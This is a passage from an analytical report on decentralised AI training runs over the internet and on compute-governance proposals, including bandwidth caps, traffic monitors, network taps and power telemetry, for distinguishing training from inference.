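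Nous Research also reports that it used its network for all the post-training of Hermes 4.3, which started from the existing open model Seed-OSS-36B-Base.

Pluralis Research has trained several models by splitting each one across many machines:

- Epoch AI lists an 8-billion-parameter model among the three largest internet runs up to December 2025, along with INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which implies at least 6 × 10²² FLOP.
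- For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world.
- In June 2026 it trained another 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of high-end and gaming chips, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article.
- Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, on 62.4 billion tokens. The company calls it a systems test, and it took only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twelfth of INTELLECT-1's total.

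The Pluralis runs are more notable for their hardware than for their compute. A rule that covers only specialised AI chips, or only sites with at least 16 H100s, would miss someone who contributes a single gaming card.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model is the largest well-documented run over the internet. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes

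6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Participants needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips but no advance approval. A blockchain coordinated them, and a program tested their updates on small samples of text and chose up to 20 contributors for each round. On average, about 17 contributed to a round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

The method, SparseLoCo, combines 30 local steps with sparsification, 2-bit values and error feedback. From every block of 4,096 entries, a server sends the 64 largest, each as a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position. A full update would contain 64 times as many entries at 32 bits each, so the compression factor is

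64 × 32 ÷ (2 + 12) ≈ 146.

This confirms the paper's figure of "more than 146×", which doesn't include the reduction from local steps. With local steps, a server sends about 4,400 times less data than if it sent 32-bit gradients at every step.

Lidin and colleagues also report that the servers spent 94.5% of their time computing, with 20 minutes of training followed by an average of 70 seconds for everything else. They say each server's connection was limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads.

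The percentage follows from the two times, but the times don't fit those speeds. One compressed update is about 15.8 Gbit, so uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other servers at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of a server's eight chips. In either case, each server could download at about 4 Gbit/s and upload at about 0.9 Gbit/s. If the lower speeds are right, the servers spent at most about two thirds of their time computing.

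Average traffic doesn't depend on which reading is correct. With 20 contributors, each server uploaded about 12 Mbit/s and downloaded about 235 Mbit/s over a full cycle. Each server uploaded less than a quarter as much as an INTELLECT-1 server but did about 40% more computing, so an observer who ranked the two runs' compute by their uploads would get the order wrong.

The servers had no direct connections to one another. Each uploaded its update to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there. An inspector looking for links between the servers would have found only ordinary traffic to a cloud provider.

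Covenant-72B did well for its compute. The table gives the average of the seven test scores that Lidin and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6 × 10²² | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3% |
| Consilience 40B | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6% |
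| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3% |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute. It did better than K2 on general knowledge and school science, and worse on common sense. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored higher on average but used about 75% more compute.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fully controlled, and a newer model should benefit from better data. They also finished the run with a short phase on higher-quality text that included instructions and mathematics, which may have raised some scores. The results rule out a severe loss of quality at this scale, but they are compatible with a compute penalty like the one Charles and colleagues measured with eight workers.

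### The record claimed for DiLoCoX-107B

0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it had already trained a larger model than Covenant-72B. The company describes DiLoCoX-107B, which it developed with China Mobile, as the largest decentralised AI model on record, and says the training ran over ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connections.

The technical paper, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), describes a much smaller achievement. The team used 160 chips and imitated a slow network by limiting their connections to 1 Gbit/s with software. They trained on a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia for 4,000 steps, compared with roughly 160,000 for Covenant-72B.

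Qi and colleagues give no token count, but their system processed 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, a full year of training would have covered about 118 billion tokens and taken 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of Covenant-72B's total. Matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken more than nine years. The claim to a record can hold only for the number of parameters.

The experiment showed that a model of this size can begin training over such a link. It ran about 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism, which processed 10.4 tokens per second at 1 Gbit/s. But its loss after 4,000 steps was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, although it is nearly 8%, about twice the largest gap that Charles and colleagues found with eight workers.

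0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the results. The start-up Macrocosmos has also announced a run at this scale, in *Orion-100B*. An observer needs both the parameter count and the token count to compare any of these runs by compute.

### Reinforcement learning in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect made its next model by improving QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, through two weeks of reinforcement learning (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Volunteers' machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems. A central cluster that the company trusted did all the gradient calculations, so no gradients crossed the slow links.

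The largest transfer was the new version of the model, which the cluster sent out after each round. It was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. The training was asynchronous, so this delay had little effect. More than 80% of the run's compute was outside the central cluster.

The model improved only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. The run is good evidence that the system works over slow links, but weak evidence that it can produce large improvements.

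### How far these runs are from the frontier

The table brings the main runs together. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Link speed | Method | Time lost to communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | DiLoCo, 8-bit updates | 4–17% | somewhat below LLaMA-2-7B |
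| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | about 0.6 Gbit/s | asynchronous reinforcement learning | very little | slightly above its starting model |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 2025 | 107 billion | – (4,000 steps) | – | 1 Gbit/s, imitated | local steps, low-rank and 4-bit updates | – | loss 8% above ordinary training |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion when tested | 2.9 × 10²³ | internet | DeMo | – | below INTELLECT-1 |
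| Pluralis 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | – | at least 6 × 10²² | internet | compressed pipeline | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5 Gbit/s reported, perhaps 4 | SparseLoCo | 5.5% reported | level with LLM360 K2 |
| Pluralis 8B | June 2026 | 8 billion | – | – | internet | pipeline | – | – |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | internet | pipeline | – | – |

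In December 2025, Epoch AI reported a thousandfold gap in compute between the largest internet runs and xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by its figures. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so it didn't change the estimate. It used a seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute, so outsiders can't calculate the current gap. It has probably widened since Grok 4, because frontier compute had been growing about fivefold a year.

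The gap in computing speed may be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 places filled. By that estimate, Fairwater is nearly 4,000 times as fast and could repeat the Covenant-72B run in less than half an hour.

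### Large companies and dedicated fibre

Companies with frontier amounts of compute also train across several buildings or sites, but over much faster links. Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is building a network to train models across its large AI sites in different regions.

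Companies rarely publish the speed of these links, though customers can buy 800 Gbit/s lines from KT. Google DeepMind's test at 2 to 5 Gbit/s is the clearest example of a large company using slow links, but its 12-billion-parameter model was very small by the company's standards.

Epoch AI worked out what a frontier company would need if it did not try to reduce communication. In its example, 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre share a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's total. They train a model with 72 trillion parameters and synchronise it about every five seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 million Gbit/s, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. This would take about 120 fibre pairs. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

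A company that can afford the data centres can therefore afford the fibre. Unless it wants to avoid a rule, it has little reason to accept the extra engineering and possible loss of quality that come with very slow links. Cutting traffic a hundredfold would lower the requirement to 60,000 Gbit/s, little more than one pair of fibres can carry. That is still hundreds of times the speed in either American cluster definition, so a run of this extreme size would need fast links even then.

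### What a better-funded project could do

The developers of all these runs chose to publicise them. A government or company that wanted to keep a run secret wouldn't appear in the record. The small size of the public runs is weak evidence of what such a developer could do, because the start-ups had access to few chips. Covenant-72B used at most about 160 chips at a time, if every participant brought the minimum of eight.

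Adding chips at each site wouldn't necessarily require faster links. Suppose Covenant AI had used 64 chips at each of its 20 sites instead of eight, and had increased the batch size eightfold to keep them busy. The batch would then be about 63 million tokens, the same as DeepSeek-V3's. With the same model and number of local steps, each site would send as much data as before. In the roughly 80 days that the original run would have needed, the larger run could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's total.

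Nobody has tested SparseLoCo with such large batches on a model of this size, and the quality might suffer. A run with eight times the compute would produce identical traffic. Reaching Grok 4's total in the same time would take about a thousand times as many chips as Covenant AI had. A developer would then have to buy and power well over 100,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide than the traffic.

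Slow links no longer indicate that a cluster's training compute is negligible. Covenant AI trained a useful model with nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP over connections at least twenty times slower than the 100 Gbit/s in the US executive order. Its hardware was also far too small to meet the order's capacity threshold, so faster links wouldn't have brought the run under the rule. A chip-level threshold would work better for this run, because its B200s have very fast links inside the server, but it would miss the gaming cards that Pluralis used. Frontier training runs still use fast links, and no documented run over the open internet has come within a factor of several hundred of Grok 4's compute.

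## Measured network traffic as a way to tell training from inference

A traffic cap could restrict training over slow links because a regulator can set the cap far below the speed of any connection an operator would normally buy. Under the cap, each group of chips, usually called a pod in the proposals, may exchange only as much data with the outside as it needs to serve users. Communication-efficient training can stay under the cap only if it reduces training traffic to roughly the level of inference traffic.

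### The Fixed Set

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea, called Fixed Set, in 2024. A manufacturer would build a fixed number of chips into one unit, with fast links inside it and very little bandwidth to anything else, so that a buyer couldn't combine many units for a large training run. The 2022 export threshold had nearly the opposite effect because it slowed the links inside servers but not those between them.

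*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how hardware might enforce a Fixed Set. Each chip would accept fast connections only from the other chips in its unit, and would stop working if it detected new firmware or an extra chip. This complicates repairs, because chips and network cards in large clusters fail regularly and the operator needs a secure way to replace them.

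The paper also describes an adjustable cap on the number of chips that each chip may communicate with. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator could then raise or lower the cap. One way to enforce it would be to encrypt all traffic that leaves a chip and issue decryption keys only for permitted connections. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need additional hardware. It is still an open question whether a regulator could change the cap remotely without opening a security hole.

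### Setting the limit at the level of text

Scher and Thiergart adapted the Fixed Set to chips already in use. They would put special networking equipment between islands of 128 chips, with a physical switch that allows either about 1 Mbit/s or a normal speed such as 400 Gbit/s. Inspectors and security cameras would check the position of the switch. Scher and Thiergart consider this highly feasible and expect development to take less than two years.

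They calculated the limit from what inference needs. Meta's developers reported that 16 chips running Llama 3.1 405B can read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second, so 128 chips could read about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The incoming traffic is therefore

40,000 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second, or 85 KB/s.

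Models write answers more slowly than they read incoming text, and produce about 17 KB/s of outgoing traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, which is about 1.5 times what the incoming text requires.

They then allowed for communication-efficient training by assuming, based on research available in 2024, that local steps could cut traffic a hundredfold and gradient compression another hundredfold. This would reduce the training traffic of a 128-chip island from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s, which is still 105 times the cap. They wanted training to take about 100 times as long as it would with normal links, so the suggested cap is just low enough. They offer the figures as an illustration, since the two savings may not simply multiply and the compression result came from fine-tuning an existing model.

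The gap is narrower for pipeline parallelism, in which islands exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this takes at least 1,000 times as much data as the tokens themselves, compared with 1.5 million times for uncompressed gradients. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would still be very restrictive, because even a narrow model that sends 5,000 16-bit numbers per token could train on only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing those numbers a hundredfold, as Ramasinghe and colleagues later did, would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate at which Llama 3.1 405B was trained.

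### The estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, repeated the comparison for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient is 1.342 TB. If each node (a server or rack that holds a copy of the model) sends and receives one gradient every 10 seconds, its traffic is

2 × 1.342 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

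Sarbakysh and Moskvin round this down to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Scher and Thiergart round the rack's 1.4 MB/s of inference traffic to 10⁶ bytes per second, which makes training traffic about 100,000 times as large. The unrounded figure is slightly above the 1 MB/s limit they later propose, so a rack this busy would need a higher cap or compressed text. They think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring the rack's traffic below 90 KB/s.

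### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a working monitor under Scher's supervision. They rented two servers from Microsoft's cloud service, each with two A100 chips, and connected them with a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the data passing in and out and reported the totals every 15 seconds. Most of the results are five-minute averages.

The training runs used ordinary web text to train two models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. The inference runs used Llama 2 70B to generate text, a second model to generate 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images, and a third to generate five-second videos.

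| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, exchanging updates every 500 steps | almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Writing text | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | up to about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | less than images |

Ordinary training therefore produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the training runs split each model across all four chips, which then had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. Plain data parallelism would have produced less traffic.

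The monitor raised an alert if traffic stayed above 1 MB/s or if the servers exchanged more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to test whether a developer could train below these limits. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged the run because each exchange of updates produced a spike at least 150 times the 1 MB/s limit. An update for a model with 8 billion parameters is 16 GB at 16 bits per number, so a single exchange is also eight times the hourly limit.

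The test is encouraging but small. 100 GB amounts to only about six exchanges of 16 GB each. The run also used DiLoCo in its basic form, without the 4-bit updates, fragments and sparsification that later methods add. Its spikes were easy to see partly because the servers sent whole updates at once.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list further limitations. Their prototype had four chips and ran small models, while real inference services may use dozens of chips across many servers. Their tests left out the experiments that take up much of a laboratory's computing time, as well as non-AI work such as weather simulation. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at graphs of the traffic. The monitor covered only the main network card and the links inside each server, and a complete one would have to cover every connection.

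The most serious weakness is that the monitor is software running on the operator's own machines, so the operator controls what it reports. The paper calls the monitor "trivially spoofable". It could support voluntary reporting between parties that already partly trust each other, but a treaty between rivals would need equipment that the operator can't alter. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has built a prototype that uses a separate network processor to limit the bandwidth of a tray of chips, which is a step in that direction.

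### How much margin a low cap leaves

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that communication-efficient training undermines the idea of limiting bandwidth, because DeepMind has shown that training can work with a hundredth of the usual traffic. This objection is strong against a cap set just below what ordinary training needs, but much weaker against one set just above what inference needs. The following table starts from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rounded figure of 10¹¹ bytes per second and compares the traffic left after such reductions with both proposed caps.

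| Reduction in training traffic | Remaining traffic | Compared with 1 MB/s | Compared with 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GB/s | 100,000 times | 800,000 times |
| 200-fold, as in INTELLECT-1 | 500 MB/s | 500 times | 4,000 times |
| 2,000-fold, roughly as in Covenant-72B | 50 MB/s | 50 times | 400 times |
| 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart assumed | 10 MB/s | 10 times | 80 times |

The reductions for the two real runs are half those given earlier because they are measured against a 16-bit gradient instead of a 32-bit one. A 2,000-fold reduction is about the largest demonstrated in a large, well-documented run, and it still leaves traffic at 50 times the higher cap. Rounding doesn't change the result much. With DeepSeek-V3's real step time of about 20 seconds and a cap that applies to each direction separately, the factor is 34 instead of 50.

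If the link is the only bottleneck, a run would also take longer by these factors. DeepSeek-V3's main run would have taken about 54 days at its normal pace. With a 2,000-fold reduction and a 1 MB/s cap, it would take more than seven years. With a 10,000-fold reduction and the same cap, it would take about a year and a half, which a determined government might accept. Scher and Thiergart's lower cap would extend that run to nearly 12 years, so a regulator who expects training methods to keep improving has good reason to choose the lower cap.

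In the actual training run of Covenant-72B, a model about a ninth the size of DeepSeek-V3, each server averaged about 29 MB/s of downloads, far above either cap, but only about 1.5 MB/s of uploads, just above the 1 MB/s cap. A cap therefore has to cover both downloads and uploads.

A cap at ordinary network speeds would leave no margin. A 2,000-fold reduction leaves 50 MB/s, or 0.4 Gbit/s, which fits easily within a basic 1 Gbit/s Ethernet connection and is less than a sixtieth of the 25 Gbit/s in the draft treaty's cluster definition. Scher and Thiergart warn that even 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for an island to join a distributed run, and their cap is a five-hundredth of that. Even the 1 MB/s cap would give a rack of 72 chips less than a seventh of the upload speed of a typical home.

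Limits this low also require the monitored link to be the only way to move data between islands. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each island to block radio signals, since even a modest unmonitored connection would have more bandwidth than the cap allows.

### Training that sends less data

The comparison so far assumes that developers train all of a model's parameters on large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the machines that write answers can account for most of the compute, and they exchange no gradients. Under a cap, they would still receive new versions of the model more slowly. At 1 MB/s, each version in INTELLECT-2 would have taken 17 hours to arrive instead of about 14 minutes. But inference services must also load new models occasionally, so the effect on reinforcement learning depends on how often the rule permits a large download.

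Fine-tuning can also change only a small part of a model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves a large matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones that modify its output. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the gradient for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix is 256 times smaller. LoRA normally starts from an already trained model, so it is a bigger problem for a rule against improving existing models than for a limit on training new ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether related methods could train a model from scratch, and did not test reinforcement learning.

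Scher and Thiergart raise the broader concern that developers could eventually use most of their compute to have models write high-quality training data, and relatively little to update parameters. Writing the data is inference, so a traffic cap would permit it. The cap would then restrict only a small part of the compute that goes into a new model.

A cap also does nothing about training that stays inside one island, and an island large enough for efficient inference can do a good deal. At 40% of their peak speed, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. In a year, that comes to

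5 × 10¹⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main run and more than three times that of Covenant-72B. A cap on traffic between such islands could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁴. Each new generation of chips lets a single island do more computation, which weakens any rule that fixes the number of chips per island.

### Inference that sends more data

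Inference on large models can also produce as much traffic as training, because inference needs little outside bandwidth only if the island holds a complete copy of the model. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, and developers often use many more chips than the minimum to make inference more efficient.

Suppose an operator divided this model between two islands, with the first half of the layers on one and the second half on the other. The model represents each token between layers by 16,384 numbers, which take about 33 KB at 16 bits each. At 40,000 tokens per second, the link between the islands would carry

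40,000 × 33 KB ≈ 1.3 GB/s.

That is 1,300 times the higher cap and not far below the 2–3 GB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over several islands can take even more bandwidth, because tokens have to be sent to their experts at many layers. The prototype didn't test this because its language model fitted on one server, so the connection to the other server carried little more than requests and answers.

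Traffic volume therefore separates training from inference only at the edge of an island that holds the whole model. A monitor on every server would flag legitimate inference, and a monitor at the edge of a large data centre could miss a training run inside it. The regulator has to match the size of the islands to that of current models, even though larger islands can do more training on their own. Larger islands also serve more users, so they need a higher cap, but their gradient traffic need not grow, which shrinks the margin further.

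Image generation is another source of false positives. The image model in the prototype reached 700 KB/s while handling one request every two seconds. That is within the 1 MB/s limit but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's cap. At twice the request rate, the peaks could exceed 1 MB/s too. The hourly allowance of 2 GB works out to an average of about 560 KB/s, so a server sending images at 700 KB/s for a full hour would exceed it.

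Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest setting each cluster's limit according to the kind of inference it does and how many requests it handles. Scher and Thiergart would restrict most islands to text and supervise the rest more closely. Either solution requires the regulator to know more about the operator's business than a single cap would, and the operator has an incentive to argue for a generous limit.

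Loading a model causes the largest spike in network traffic during ordinary inference. At 125 KB/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow short periods at full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a stricter arrangement, in which the operator first places the model on a server that the inspector trusts, and the inspector checks the model before it enters the island. Loading sends data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from an exchange of gradients.

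### Network taps

A cap uses only the amount and timing of traffic, so the operator can encrypt everything that crosses the boundary. A network tap copies the traffic, and an inspector who can read its content can check much more than whether a cluster is training. For example, the inspector could run the recorded requests through the declared model and compare the results with the answers the cluster sent.

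*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for countries that don't trust each other. The operator and the inspector would each provide computers to repeat samples of the declared work, and would cross-check the results under rules that protect confidential information.

Choosing where to measure is a problem for taps, as it is for caps. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that traffic entering or leaving a data centre passes through every level of its network, while traffic between chips can stay within the lower levels. A tap near the top can therefore miss traffic below it. Taps closer to the chips capture more, but the inspector would need more of them and have to protect much more sensitive data. A cap reveals less and is easier to build, but it can't show which model the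 operator is running.

### Recognising training from power and memory use

Regulators could also look for training in the behaviour of the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. Unlike a traffic cap, this approach could detect training inside a single island and doesn't rely on developers exchanging gradients often, so communication-efficient training weakens it much less directly.

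The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. That rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre, where most jobs are legitimate. If 10,000 jobs included ten training runs, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 300 others, so only about one alarm in 30 would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari point out that operators can adjust the classifier's threshold, but fewer false alarms would mean more missed training runs.

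These readings also have to be genuine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that software the operator controls normally collects them, which is the same weakness as in the traffic prototype. An inspector could instead measure electricity from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports 97% accuracy with this approach on model families the classifier had not seen.

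Physical measurements also produce false positives. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on power traces from several kinds of work. When inference requests arrived in a regular rhythm, all three rules classified the inference as training in at least 97% of cases, because the power draw rose and fell much as it does when chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. The same inference might stay well below a traffic cap, so an inspector who also measured network traffic could dismiss some of the false alarms from the power data.

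## Forecasts, and the measures proposed in place of interconnect speed

Rules that rely on detecting large data centres work only as long as nobody can do frontier training outside them. How long that will last depends mainly on how many chips internet-based training projects can gather, according to a forecast Epoch AI published in December 2025.

### The growth of training over the internet

Epoch AI found that the compute of internet runs had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the time needed to close it would be

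years ≈ log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5).

Epoch AI estimates that the gap would take five and a half years to close, which is the middle of 2031. That implies a gap of about 2,000-fold, close to the one between Consilience and Grok 4. Epoch AI's rounded figure of 1,000-fold would give five years. The result is more sensitive to the growth rate. A 600,000-fold rise is 20-fold a year over four and a half years but only 14-fold a year over five, and at 14-fold the gap would take more than seven years to close.

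Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop this growth soon. INTELLECT-1 relied on only two savings, local steps and 8-bit updates. Sending 4-bit values for a quarter of the entries would in theory shrink each exchange eightfold, so the same connections could serve a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so compute would rise 64-fold. Exchanging the model in fragments during training could double its size again, for another factor of four. Together, these changes would allow

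6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 30 times Covenant-72B's total and a thirtieth of Grok 4's. The estimate assumes that the savings multiply in full, which is optimistic for sparsification.

Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge how far the networks could grow.

One possible source of compute is the world's stock of idle chips. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. A network that used a small share of the idle chips could therefore rival any single site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* supports the premise that much of the stock lies outside the leading companies, but adds that their share may grow a lot within a few years. A chip that is idle only at night is also of limited use to a months-long run, and Epoch AI thinks most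 of the idle capacity is out of reach.

The second comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4's generation. This estimate is generous because it assumes the network would run at its peak throughout. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation is a very different kind of work, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI.

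Bitcoin gives the highest limit. Its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a 1 GW AI site that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison is only about how much money strangers will put into a network that pays them.

From the last two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that with longer training their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says the current growth could therefore last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. They would take about three to six years at fourfold growth a year, which is the rate at which the gap to the frontier is closing. Epoch AI's estimate would be right if the limits rose fivefold a year, but it does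 not argue that they will.

This makes the conclusion that internet training won't catch up this decade look stronger. Even the Bitcoin-sized run would use only six times Grok 4's compute, and frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, increases that much in about 13 months. Epoch AI adds that frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Even if an internet run matched their compute, the methods that save bandwidth would cost the model some quality.

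### The forecast against the runs of 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the growth rate "very significant" in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). At 20-fold annual growth, the record would have risen about tenfold in the nine months after the forecast, from Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁴. The largest well-documented run is still Covenant-72B, from March 2026, which used a sixth of that compute. It was close to the trend when it appeared, but later runs have fallen far below the trend.

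*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis's summer run, in which 330 contributors, mostly using consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, around 5% of Covenant-72B's total. Macrocosmos trained its 100-billion-parameter model on only 1.1 billion tokens, or 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, before stopping because of the cost. Prime Intellect had aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre.

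One project from the same summer is hard to place on the trend. In Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants competed to improve a shared model of 8.6 billion parameters. Anyone could download the current best version, train it further on their own hardware and submit the result, which replaced the old version if it predicted text reliably better. New versions replaced the old one 203 times in 70 days, or about every eight hours. A full copy of the model is 17 GB, so the successful versions averaged less than 5 Mbit/s of data.

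Dendrite Holdings reports a score of 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. But nobody has reproduced the results, and the developers haven't documented whether the training data included test questions or how much compute was used in total. To match Covenant-72B's compute, the participants would have had to train on about 9 trillion tokens between them, including those used for losing entries.

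Nine months is a short test, since record run sizes rise in jumps and a large run may be under way without publicity. Still, the publicly known runs suggest that growth has slowed to well below 20-fold a year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. If unpublished frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest used nearly 8,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B by October 2026. Even at the forecast's growth rates, closing that gap would take another six and a half years.

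Regulators may have less time than that, because legal thresholds stay fixed while frontier training compute grows. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, about 20 and 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. At 20-fold annual growth from March 2026, training runs over the internet would cross the European threshold in spring 2027 and the Californian one around the end of that year. At fivefold annual growth, they would cross them in early 2028 and mid-2029. A network the size of Folding@home would be enough to reach the European threshold but not the Californian one.

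Epoch AI similarly concludes that if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres, a rule can reach only models larger than those that internet projects can train, because developers can train smaller ones elsewhere. In March 2026 that size limit was still low. *ImportAI 449* describes the internet-trained Covenant-72B as a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

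### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Frontier companies can buy the chips but may struggle to find enough electricity for them in one place, so Epoch AI gave an example of a training run shared by 23 sites. The design would draw 10 GW from spare capacity at gas power plants in the eastern United States, with each plant supplying 300 to 800 MW to a nearby data centre. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell chips.

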